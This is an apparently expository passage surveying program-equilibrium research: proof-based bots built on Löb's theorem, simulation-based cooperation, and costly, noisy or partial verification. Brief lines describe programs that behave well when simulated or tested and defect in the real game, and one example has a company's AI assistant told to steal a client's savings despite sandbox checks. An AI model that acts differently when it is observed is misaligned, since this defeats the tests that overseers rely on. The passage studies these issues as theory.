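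In a formal proof, every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a program can check the proof mechanically. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, which turns "this program cooperates" into a statement of arithmetic. The programs below mostly use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, because the proof is short. If the other program is DefectBot, which always defects, no such proof exists as long as arithmetic is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, so FairBot defects. For the same reason, FairBot never cooperates with any program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call programs with this property unexploitable.

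Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft, but this is harder to see. Each cooperates only after finding a proof that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first. Alice's program seems to have to prove that Bob's program proves that Alice's program proves something, and so on without end. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, recalls that he and the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face the question of what two FairBots do all got it wrong at first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report putting the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who had about five minutes to discuss it in small groups. Around 95% predicted that the programs would defect.

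### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □p be the arithmetical statement that p has a proof, and let ⊢ p mean that arithmetic proves p. Löb's theorem is then

if ⊢ (□p → p), then ⊢ p.

By Löb's theorem, if arithmetic can prove that p is true whenever p has a proof, then arithmetic can prove p. This is surprising because "if p has a proof, then p is true" seems harmless for any p. Critch uses the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which has not been proved. Arithmetic can prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, it is true" only if it can also prove the hypothesis itself.

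For FairBots, the premise of the theorem follows from their code. Let A be the statement that Alice's FairBot cooperates with Bob's, and B the statement that Bob's cooperates with Alice's. The derivation by Barasz and colleagues has five steps, in which ∧ means "and":

1. From the two programs' code, ⊢ (□B → A) and ⊢ (□A → B).
2. Together these give ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each part, so ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
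4. Steps 2 and 3 give ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ A ∧ B.

There is therefore a proof that both FairBots cooperate, and each one finds it and cooperates. The derivation doesn't require the two programs to have the same text. Alice and Bob can write their FairBots in different programming languages, and the programs can even search for proofs from different axioms, if the two sets of axioms have enough arithmetic in common.

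The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself, much as Howard's program contained a quotation of its own instructions. Critch and colleagues use a sentence Ψ that means "if Ψ has a proof, the agents cooperate". Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then arithmetic also contains a proof that Ψ has a proof, and combining the two gives a proof that the agents cooperate. Agents that can find such a proof do cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, the agents cooperate, which is what Ψ means. This reasoning is therefore a proof of Ψ, so the agents cooperate.

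The argument works only for cooperation, although mutual defection may look just as self-consistent. FairBot's code makes it cooperate when it finds a proof that its counterpart cooperates, but has no instruction to defect when it finds a proof that its counterpart defects.

### Why PrudentBot makes a second check

FairBot gets 2 points against CooperateBot, when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this FairBot's main flaw and designed PrudentBot to avoid it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. The table gives the payoffs from the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, with Alice's first.

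| | Bob: CooperateBot | Bob: DefectBot | Bob: FairBot | Bob: PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: FairBot | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Alice: PrudentBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

The second check needs a stronger set of axioms. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires showing that no such proof exists. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would cooperate. Peano arithmetic cannot rule this out because it cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PrudentBot therefore makes the second check in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without this axiom, PrudentBot would not cooperate even with its own copies.

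Critch and colleagues also suggest that PrudentBots, by exploiting CooperateBots, could drive them out of a population of programs, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described so far isn't strictly a program, because a program game requires every program to stop and FairBot's search for a proof might never stop. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement has a proof. Critch therefore limited the search to proofs of at most k characters. The limit counts characters rather than lines because even a three-line proof might include a line too long for any computer to store. Critch and colleagues named the resulting program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot.

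If its budget is very small, DupocBot defects against everything, because even proving that CooperateBot cooperates takes more than a few characters. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, would be ample to prove such a simple fact.

Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for such budgets. Let □ₙp mean that p has a proof of at most n characters, and let p[k] be a statement that depends on the number k. Suppose that for some threshold k₁ and some function f that grows faster than the logarithm of k,

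⊢ for all k > k₁, □_f(k) p[k] → p[k].

Then there is a threshold k₂ such that

⊢ for all k > k₂, p[k].

To apply this to two DupocBots, let f(k) = k and let p[k] be the statement that DupocBot with budget k cooperates with its copy. If p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, so the premise holds. Two DupocBots with large enough budgets therefore cooperate. This is a program equilibrium because DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so no opponent can get more than 2 against it.

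The theorem also covers programs that are not copies of each other. Critch calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. The longer the opponent's code, the longer the proofs it must be able to find. Under some technical conditions, any two G-fair programs cooperate once their limits on proof length are high enough.

If a program searches for a proof by trying all strings in alphabetical order, the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs happen to try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This suggests that a counterpart could help by supplying the proof, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

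### Programs that look friendly and defect

Critch and colleagues also studied the reverse of DupocBot, called CUPOD or CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other, even though CupodBot never defects against a program that cooperates with it. Each defects if it finds a proof that the other will defect, so by Löb's theorem both defect. Critch and colleagues conclude that if two institutions cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, revealing their inner workings could end their cooperation. Such institutions would do better to adopt a policy of cooperating on evidence of the other's cooperation before they reveal how they work.

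Another of their programs, CIMCIC, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate if it does. Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, even though they seem stuck at "I will if you will", which is close to the pair of simultaneous promises that Schelling found difficult. They also cooperate with DupocBot. Both results follow from the bounded version of Löb's theorem.

Programs can still cooperate most of the time when their choices are partly random. In one variant, a program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. Two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or at least 80% of the time when q is 0.9.

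If a counterpart's code is too complex for DupocBot to prove within its budget that the counterpart will cooperate, DupocBot defects, even if the counterpart would have cooperated. This gives counterparts a reason to write code that others can verify, but it also penalises cooperative agents whose code is complicated.

Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems. One involves DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove that its cooperation would imply defection by the opponent. The table lists all ten problems and the results that Duclaux and colleagues have since reported.

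| Problem | Result reported by Duclaux and colleagues |
|---|---|
| 1. Prove Löb's theorem by a proof that refers directly to itself | None |
| 2. Find when a population with DupocBots evolves to reward cooperation that others can verify | No theorem |
| 3. DupocBot against CupodBot | DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates |
| 4. Run two DupocBots on an ordinary computer with a practical proof search | None |
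| 5. CupodBot against CIMCIC | Depends on an open question in logic |
| 6. DupocBot against DIMCID | Both defect if the budget is large |
| 7. Extend the bounded theorem to a full logic that tracks proof lengths | None |
| 8. Write software that computes the budget each program needs | None |
| 9. Find a PrudentBot with a limited budget | It exists, but its behaviour towards a copy depends on an open question |
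| 10. Build a program for a game with a third, more harmful action | None |

Duclaux and colleagues also corrected the claim by Critch and colleagues that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. With a large budget, DIMCID defects against every program. It defects when it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", which is automatically true if DIMCID doesn't cooperate. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove this statement and make DIMCID defect, so by Löb's theorem it does defect.

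### DupocBot against CupodBot

The third problem is what happens when a suspicious program meets a trusting one. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code, including in the statement it tries to prove, gives CupodBot. Critch and colleagues saw this near-symmetry but could not rely on it, because the proof checker might treat the two actions differently. Duclaux and colleagues therefore specified a proof system that treats them alike. They added a symbol for each action to Peano arithmetic, with an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1. The axiom doesn't specify which is which, so swapping the symbols turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length.

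DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects against it. Swapping the actions turns each of these statements into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that CupodBot cooperates, which can't happen if the proof system is sound. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects by default and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates by default and gets 0.

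This holds for every budget k. Both programs search for proofs of true statements, but every such proof is longer than k. Giving both programs the same larger budget doesn't help CupodBot, because the shortest proof also gets longer. The theorem applies to this proof system, and a system that treated the two actions differently could in principle give another result.

### What Lean checked and what is still open

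Such arguments are easy to get wrong by hand, as the DIMCID example shows. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their full theory in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that software can check. The work took about two months and produced around 159,000 lines, with 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Lean checks each proof regardless of who wrote it, so readers mainly have to trust ten basic definitions, an existing library of mathematical logic, and Lean itself.

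About 96,000 of the lines prove that a proof system can verify its own proofs with limited resources, which Critch's theorem requires. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the resources needed grow in proportion to a proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues proved only that they grow no faster than a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that this is enough for DupocBot to cooperate with its copy.

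They also worked out the outcome for 69 of the 78 possible pairs of twelve programs, counting each program paired with its own copy. In the other nine, a program has to prove within its budget that another search of about the same length fails. Whether such a short proof exists depends on whether a proof system can prove, in about n symbols, that no proof of n symbols or fewer leads to a contradiction. As far as the researchers know, that question is still open.

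PrudentBot's second check raises the same open question. Barasz and colleagues had stated that limited versions of all their programs would work with the right parameters, but Critch and colleagues were less sure. Duclaux and colleagues constructed a version that uses the same budget for both checks. Two copies of it either both cooperate or both defect, depending on the answer to the open question. A larger budget for the second check might avoid the problem, but PrudentBot's attractive results in the payoff table above so far apply only to unlimited searches.

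Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations of eight programs, in which those with higher payoffs became more common. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. When they added two programs that each defect against one particular proof-searching program and cooperate with all others, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. These figures assume that the short proofs in question do not exist. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations with the original eight programs reached full cooperation. The results depend on which programs the researchers included, so they show that DupocBot can spread in some populations, but not that it generally will.

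### Running the counterpart's code

A program that cannot prove anything about its counterpart may still be able to run it. Howard had noticed that two programs that run each other never finish. In 2019 Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this, the ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program with the ε-grounded FairBot's code as input and copies the resulting action.

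Suppose Alice and Bob both submit this program. Alice's program stops at once with probability ε. Otherwise it runs Bob's, which stops with probability ε or runs Alice's again, and so on. If L is the average number of runs in this chain, counting the first, then

L = 1 + (1 − ε)L, so L = 1/ε.

With ε = 0.1, the chain has ten runs on average. The last run cooperates outright and every earlier run copies it, so Alice's program cooperates. Bob's program starts a similar chain and also cooperates.

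Now suppose Alice submits DefectBot instead. Bob's program cooperates outright with probability ε, and she gets 3. Otherwise it runs DefectBot and copies its defection, and she gets 1. On average she gets

3ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

If ε is at most 1/2, this is no more than the 2 she gets from mutual cooperation. Cooperating only some of the time doesn't do better. If her program cooperates with probability p, she averages 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which is highest at p = 1 when ε is below 1/2. Her program also can't be written to cooperate when Bob's program simulates it but defect in the real game, because it reads the same input both times.

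| ε | Average runs in each chain | Average payoff of DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 2.2 |

A lower ε deters defection more strongly but requires more computation. The largest ε that keeps cooperation stable depends on the payoffs. In Oesterheld's version of the game, a lone defector gets 4 and mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so cooperation is stable for ε up to 2/3.

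Cooper and colleagues compare the chain of simulations to a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε. The deepest simulation is the first round, and in each later round the programs respond to the one before. The comparison explains why the limit of 1/2 matches the threshold for cooperation in repeated games. In the chain, however, Alice and Bob meet only once, and the other rounds are simulated.

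### Three or more players

With three players, a program has to find out what two others will do. If it simulates both with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is below 1/2, that average is more than one, so the simulations tend to multiply and may never finish.

Running only one randomly chosen opponent's program limits the number of runs but loses information. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which players 2 and 3 can each cooperate or defect, and player 1 can punish either of them. If player 1's program runs player 2's and it defects, player 2 may have broken the agreement. But player 2's program may instead have run player 3's, found that it defected, and defected to punish player 3, so player 1 can't tell which of them to punish.

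Their solution is to fix the depth of the simulation beforehand. Each program reads a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and its time step is how many come before the first one below ε. At step 0 it acts immediately. At any later step it runs all the programs at every earlier step, by passing them the same sequence with some of the first numbers removed. Every simulation is at an earlier step than the program that started it, so the process ends. The program also has the whole simulated history, so it can identify who defected first.

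If the players share one random sequence, these programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its minmax payoff. This is almost the whole folk theorem, and the programs don't have to match exactly. If each player has only a private random sequence, the programs can sustain fewer outcomes. Cooper and colleagues characterise these outcomes and show that they still include some that Oesterheld's program can't reach, even with two players. They also prove that without shared randomness, no simulation-based program can reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. Exactly which outcomes such programs can reach is not yet known.

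However, a folk theorem holds even with private random sequences in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects of each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is such a game, since each agent starts with 1, loses 1 by cooperating and gains 2 if the other cooperates. The demand game is not, because the value of a demand depends on whether it is compatible with the other agent's demand.

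### Whether the different programs cooperate with one another

Alice might choose a proof-based program while Bob chooses a simulation-based one. Oesterheld found four flexible programs that cooperate with one another: DupocBot, CIMCIC, the ε-grounded FairBot and a modified PrudentBot. Each pair of them is an equilibrium.

DupocBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, DupocBot cooperates. If DupocBot cooperates, the ε-grounded FairBot does too, either outright or by copying DupocBot's move. So a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates would make the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

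The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε even against DefectBot, so it fails PrudentBot's original second check. Oesterheld's modified PrudentBot only has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1 and θ is 0.95, PrudentBot defects, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only one time in ten. The programmers therefore still have to choose compatible numbers, though this is far easier than agreeing on an exact program text. Oesterheld mostly sets aside limits on proof length, so his results for PrudentBot don't show how a version with a limited proof budget behaves.

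Proofs can also prevent some losses in the demand game. Suppose Alice and Bob each submit a program that demands 50 if it can prove that the other demands 50, and otherwise demands 60. The derivation for two FairBots also applies here, so they split the 100 equally even if their code differs, which exact matching did not allow. But proofs don't help agents who want different divisions. If Bob's program always demands 60, Alice's finds no proof and also demands 60, so both get nothing.

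### What each method requires of the code

| Method | What the other program must provide | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing texts (CliqueBot) | The expected text, character for character | Any other wording leads to defection |
| Searching for a proof (DupocBot) | Code whose cooperation has a short enough proof | The search may be slow, or may miss a cooperative program |
| Simulation (ε-grounded FairBot) | A complete copy that runs and stops | It takes 1/ε runs on average, and a defector sometimes profits |

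Researchers disagree about whether proof search or simulation is more practical. Critch and colleagues report Oesterheld's 2019 argument that simulation takes less computation, but reply that a well-chosen proof search can be faster, because one proof can replace a long chain of simulations. This may be true of programs written to be easy to verify. But Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about the output of code that is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network, may be difficult or impossible. A program can still simulate such a network, because running it does not require interpreting it.

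Critch and colleagues think their results may extend to agents that form beliefs in other ways, such as through machine learning. Such agents would need to represent computable functions, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about how much effort this takes. Nobody has proved that the results extend to a neural network.

To simulate Bob's program, Alice needs the complete program that Bob will use, enough computing power to run it several times, and a way to give the simulated copy the same input the real one will receive. If Bob's program can detect that it is being simulated, it can cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

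## What happens when checking is costly, noisy or partial?

The programs in the previous section read or ran each other's code without error, and skipping the check saved them nothing. Real checks may be wrong about the commitment, use so many resources that an agent would rather skip them, or reveal only part of how a counterpart decides. They may also come too late, after both sides have committed.

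These effects are easy to compute in a trust game. Alice decides whether to invest with Bob. If she does, he either honours the investment or betrays her.

| | Bob honours | Bob betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Alice invests | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alice does not invest | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice invests, Bob would get 2 by betraying her and 1 by honouring the investment, so she doesn't invest and both get nothing. If Bob can bind himself to honour the investment, and Alice can check this perfectly and for free, she invests and both get 1.

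### Reports that are sometimes wrong

Suppose Alice receives a report of what Bob has bound himself to do, and one report in ten is wrong. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (Bagwell 1995) shows that there is then no equilibrium in which Bob certainly honours the investment and Alice certainly invests. If Alice is sure that Bob has bound himself to honour it, she treats a report that he will betray her as an error and invests anyway. But if she invests whatever the report says, Bob does better by binding himself to betray her. The argument doesn't depend on the error rate, so it also applies to a report that is wrong one time in a million.

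Bagwell's theorem covers games in which a leader commits and a follower sees a report of the commitment that may be wrong. Any commitment must be able to produce any report, and the follower must have a single best reply to each commitment. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, where neither side randomises, the only possible outcomes are then those of the game in which both sides choose at the same time, so the leader gains nothing by moving first. In the trust game, this leaves only the outcome without investment.

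In the demand game, the three efficient divisions were already stable without any commitment, so all three remain stable despite the noise. The noise instead stops Alice from picking her favourite by committing first. Suppose Bob is certain that she will bind herself to 40. If he receives a report of 60, he concludes that it is wrong and still demands 60. Binding herself to 60 would get her nothing, so she binds herself to 40, as he expected.

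Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which the players randomise. They showed that the noisy game also has such an equilibrium, whose outcome approaches the one under perfect observation as the noise shrinks.

In this equilibrium of the trust game with error rate ε, Bob binds himself to honour with probability 1 − ε. Alice invests after every good report, and after a bad report with probability (1 − 3ε)/(2 − 3ε). If ε is 0.1, Bob honours 90% of the time and Alice invests after about 41% of bad reports. A bad report is then as likely to be false (0.9 × 0.1) as true (0.1 × 0.9), so investing after one yields zero on average, and Alice is willing to do it. Because she invests after some bad reports, Bob is indifferent between honouring and betraying. Alice's average payoff is 1 − 2ε, or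 0.8, and Bob's is about 0.94. If ε is above 1/3, trust fails because Bob would rather betray Alice even if she invested only after good reports.

The two results differ in how certain the follower is before the report arrives. In Bagwell's equilibria the follower is completely certain, so no evidence can change its mind, but with even a little doubt, a report can. Suppose that in the demand game Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that Alice has bound herself to 60 and a 95% chance that she has bound herself to 40, and that 1% of reports are wrong. After a report of 60, he should think it about 84% likely that she is bound to 60. Demanding 60 would then bring him about 10 points on average, while demanding 40 would bring him 40, so he demands 40.

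Agents that meet unfamiliar counterparts will usually have at least that much doubt, so the mixed equilibrium is the better guide to what happens when checks are accurate. But Bob is indifferent between honouring and betraying in that equilibrium, so his own payoffs give him no reason to honour exactly 90% of the time. The figure is more plausible as a description of a population in which nine out of ten trustees have bound themselves to honour. The outcome without investment also remains an equilibrium, so an accurate check makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it.

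### Checks that cost something

A perfectly accurate check causes a similar problem if Alice has to pay for it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. In the previous section, programs used simulation to cooperate with differently worded counterparts. Here only one player can simulate, and it has to decide whether simulation is worth the price.

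Suppose a check lowers Alice's payoff by c, where c is less than 1/2. If she always checked, Bob would always honour, and she would then do better to invest without checking. But if she never checked, Bob would betray her. Both therefore have to randomise.

Let h be the probability that Bob honours. If Alice invests blindly, she averages h − (1 − h) = 2h − 1. If she checks first, she invests only when Bob is going to honour, and averages h − c. She is willing to mix the two only if they are equal:

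2h − 1 = h − c, so h = 1 − c.

Let q be the probability that Alice checks. Bob gets 1 if he honours. If he betrays, he gets 2 when she hasn't checked and 0 when she has, for an average of 2(1 − q). He is willing to randomise between honouring and betraying only if the two pay the same on average, so 2(1 − q) = 1 and q = 1/2. Alice therefore checks half the time. Bob honours with probability 1 − c, and the average payoffs are 1 − 2c for Alice and 1 for Bob.

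Alice loses 2c compared with perfect, free checking, but spends only c/2 of this on checks. She loses another c because Bob sometimes betrays her when she hasn't checked, and the remaining c/2 because she sometimes discovers a planned betrayal and doesn't invest. If c is above 1/2, checking is never worthwhile and she never invests.

The table compares an imperfect free check with an accurate costly one. It gives Alice's average payoff first.

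| Error rate or cost | Free check with this error rate | Accurate check at this cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.98, 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.80, 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.50, 0.80 | 0.50, 1 |
| 0.4 | 0, 0 | 0.20, 1 |

Noise and cost reduce Alice's payoff by the same amount because they create the same problem. If Bob always honoured his commitment, Alice would learn nothing from checking, so she would ignore a noisy check and skip a costly one. Bob therefore has to betray her occasionally for the check to be worth using.

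When checking costs less, Alice still checks half the time, but Bob becomes more honest. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved more generally that as the cost changes, the simulator's strategy stays constant and the simulated player's strategy changes linearly, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium changes form.

In the paper's example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and considers letting a company's AI assistant manage them. Honest management would earn $50,000, which she and the company would split equally, but the assistant could also steal all her savings. For $7,000, she can hire a programmer to run the assistant in a sandbox. In one equilibrium, she does this five times out of six, and 7% of the time the company instructs the assistant to steal. Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000. In another, the company usually instructs the assistant to steal,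 and Alice declines without checking.

Their general theorem covers games in which lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle, meaning that both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the simulated player could credibly commit to an action. If simulation reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, and barring certain ties in the payoffs, such a game has a new equilibrium that is better for both players than any of the old ones.

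### Randomness that a check cannot predict

In that model, a simulation reveals Bob's exact action, even if his program chooses it at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The simulator learns the probability of each action but not which one the program will pick. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, simulating a program that plays each move a third of the time would be useless.

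This change removes the whole gain in the trust game. Suppose Bob's program honours with probability h, and Alice pays c to learn h. She has already spent c when she decides whether to invest, so she invests whenever 2h − 1 is at least zero, which means whenever the program honours at least half the time. (This assumes, as the paper does, that Alice invests when she is indifferent.) Bob prefers a program that honours exactly half the time to any more honest one, because Alice still invests after checking and he betrays her more often. But investing with this program earns Alice nothing on average, so she loses c overall. She therefore stops checking, and the game returns to no investment.

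Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues extend this result to every game in which the simulated player sees the simulator's move before responding and never picks a response that is worse for both players than another available one. In these games, revealing only probabilities adds no equilibrium that is better for both players than the old ones.

Verification becomes useful again if Alice has a safer way to invest that is better than walking away. In one example, full trust gives both players 20 if Bob honours it, but Alice loses 100 if he betrays her. Partial trust gives both players 10 if he honours it, and she loses only 25 if he doesn't. Bob can't see which she has chosen. If his program honours less than about 88% of the time, she switches from full to partial trust. Bob doesn't want that, so he stops at 88%, where Alice still earns almost 6 before the cost of checking. When that cost is low,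 there is an equilibrium in which both profit. Bob mostly submits the 88% program but sometimes submits one that always betrays, and Alice either checks or partially trusts him without checking.

### When the ability to check leaves agents worse off

The ability to check a counterpart can also prevent cooperation that would happen without it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which Alice proposes a joint project that would earn her and Bob 100 each. Bob would keep his share in an account protected by a four-letter password. If Alice guessed it, she would end up with 200 and he with −10. If she guessed wrong, she would go to jail, with a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so she doesn't try, and the project goes ahead. But if she can easily simulate Bob's choice of password, she will steal his money. Bob expects this and refuses to join, so neither earns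 anything.

Unpredictable randomness would help here, because Bob's money would be safe if Alice could learn only that he picks a password at random. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that revealing only probabilities can be better for both players when cooperation depends on privacy. Hidden randomness can therefore make the joint project possible, even though it undermines the trust game.

The checker can also lose while the other side gains. If Alice is certain to check Bob's demand in the demand game before she makes her own, Bob binds himself to 60 and she has to accept 40. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that being able to check can harm Alice even if checking is free and voluntary, because it gives Bob a way to commit. In some games, both players do best when checking is neither free nor prohibitively expensive. For arbitrary games, deciding whether checking will help is computationally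 hard.

### Cooperating on a single number

Even an agent that could inspect its counterpart's code might not be able to use it. A neural network that takes another network as input needs an input at least as large as that network, but most successful models are far larger than their inputs. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) therefore studies how much agents can achieve if each sees only a single number that measures how different their policies are. A mediator might supply this number, or the agents might learn that they came from the same code base.

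In one simple model, each agent picks a threshold. It cooperates if the difference it observes is at or below that threshold, and otherwise defects. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error, drawn separately for each agent. If the errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and both agents set their threshold at 1, the gap is zero, the observed difference never exceeds 1, and both always cooperate.

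Alice gains nothing by lowering her threshold to 0.9 so that she can defect more often. The gap is then 0.1. She cooperates if 0.1 plus her error is at most 0.9, which happens 80% of the time, and Bob cooperates if 0.1 plus his error is at most 1, which happens 90% of the time. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used so far, Alice averages exactly 2, the same as before. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for lone defection, as in the paper's example, her average would fall from 3 to 2.9.

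An agent can be too lenient, however. If both thresholds are 1.5, Alice does better by lowering hers to 0.9. She then cooperates only 30% of the time while Bob still cooperates 90% of the time, and she averages 2.5. The paper proves that with evenly spread errors, two agents cooperate in equilibrium only if they choose the same threshold and it is no higher than the largest possible error. Thresholds of zero or below, which lead to constant defection, are also stable.

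The equilibria depend heavily on the shape of the noise. If the errors follow a bell curve, then in every equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the agents share a threshold no higher than the peak of the curve. Each agent then cooperates at most half the time and gets an average payoff of at most 1.5. More precise measurement doesn't help, because Alice can make her change smaller to match. If the payoff for mutual cooperation is 3, higher thresholds can also be stable. For example, with a threshold one standard deviation above the peak, each agent cooperates about 84% of the time.

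This noise does less damage than Bagwell's because it affects a different kind of choice. In the trust game, Alice is tempted to ignore bad reports because she gains by investing with an honest Bob. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that sees a large difference is willing to defect. An agent that changes how it responds to the signal also increases the difference that the other agent observes.

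With the right measure of difference, a one-bit signal is enough to support every outcome that gives both players at least their minmax payoff. The proof resembles the one for CliqueBot. The signal is 0 if both agents have submitted the agreed policies and 1 otherwise, and the agreed policies punish whenever the signal is 1. The agents need very little information, but whoever computes the signal has to examine both policies reliably.

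Less artificial measures of similarity can also narrow the possible outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues consider symmetric games where each player's payoff is the sum of separate effects of the two actions. They show that, under some conditions on the measure, only one equilibrium outcome can't be improved for one player without hurting the other, and that this outcome treats both players equally. The result rules out lopsided deals in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it doesn't apply to the demand game, whose payoffs can't be split up this way.

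The researchers also trained neural networks in games with more actions. Randomly initialised networks that took turns learning the best response to each other generally ended in mutual defection. Networks first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies reached partially cooperative equilibria. So agents can learn this kind of cooperation, but in these experiments they needed a suitable starting point.

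### Acting on a belief about the counterpart

Duclaux and colleagues model partial access more generally. In their model, a program receives a belief about its counterpart instead of the counterpart's code. The belief is a list of probabilities over the programs that the counterpart might have submitted, and a fixed rule, called a transparency map, determines it from the program actually submitted. At one extreme, the belief assigns probability 1 to the right program, as in an ordinary program game. At the other, the belief is the same whatever program was submitted, so it reveals nothing and the agents are back in the original game.

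DupocBot cooperates only after proving that its counterpart will cooperate. An adapted version adds a caution level α between 0 and 1. It runs its proof search against every program it believes its counterpart might be, and adds up the probabilities of those it proves will cooperate. It cooperates if the total is at least α, so with α at 0.8 it must be at least 80% sure that it faces one of these programs. Unlike DupocBot, it can be exploited, because its counterpart may be a program for which it found no proof.

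One theorem shows when partial access is useless. An agent has undetectable deviations if, whatever program it submits and whatever belief it receives, it could switch to another program that looks the same to its counterpart and takes any action it likes. If both agents can do this, the pure-strategy equilibria have the same outcomes as in the original game. One such agent is enough to rule out mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because that agent will always defect. Testing a program on sample inputs has this weakness if the program can tell the real game from the tests, because it can then behave well on every test and still defect in the real game.

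The researchers then measured how much transparency cooperation requires. They reused the eight programs from their population simulations, including DupocBot and DefectBot, and changed the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs slightly from those above: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator. Programs that resembled the true one got more weight in the beliefs. Two programs counted as similar in one version if they acted alike against most of the eight, and in the other if few edits could turn one's code structure into the other's.

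They defined transparency as the share of uncertainty about the counterpart's identity that the signal removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits, so a transparency of 0.5 leaves 1.5 bits. They varied transparency in steps of 0.01, computed all equilibria at each level, and ran the same kind of population simulation as before. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

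| Caution level α | Similarity of behaviour | Similarity of code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

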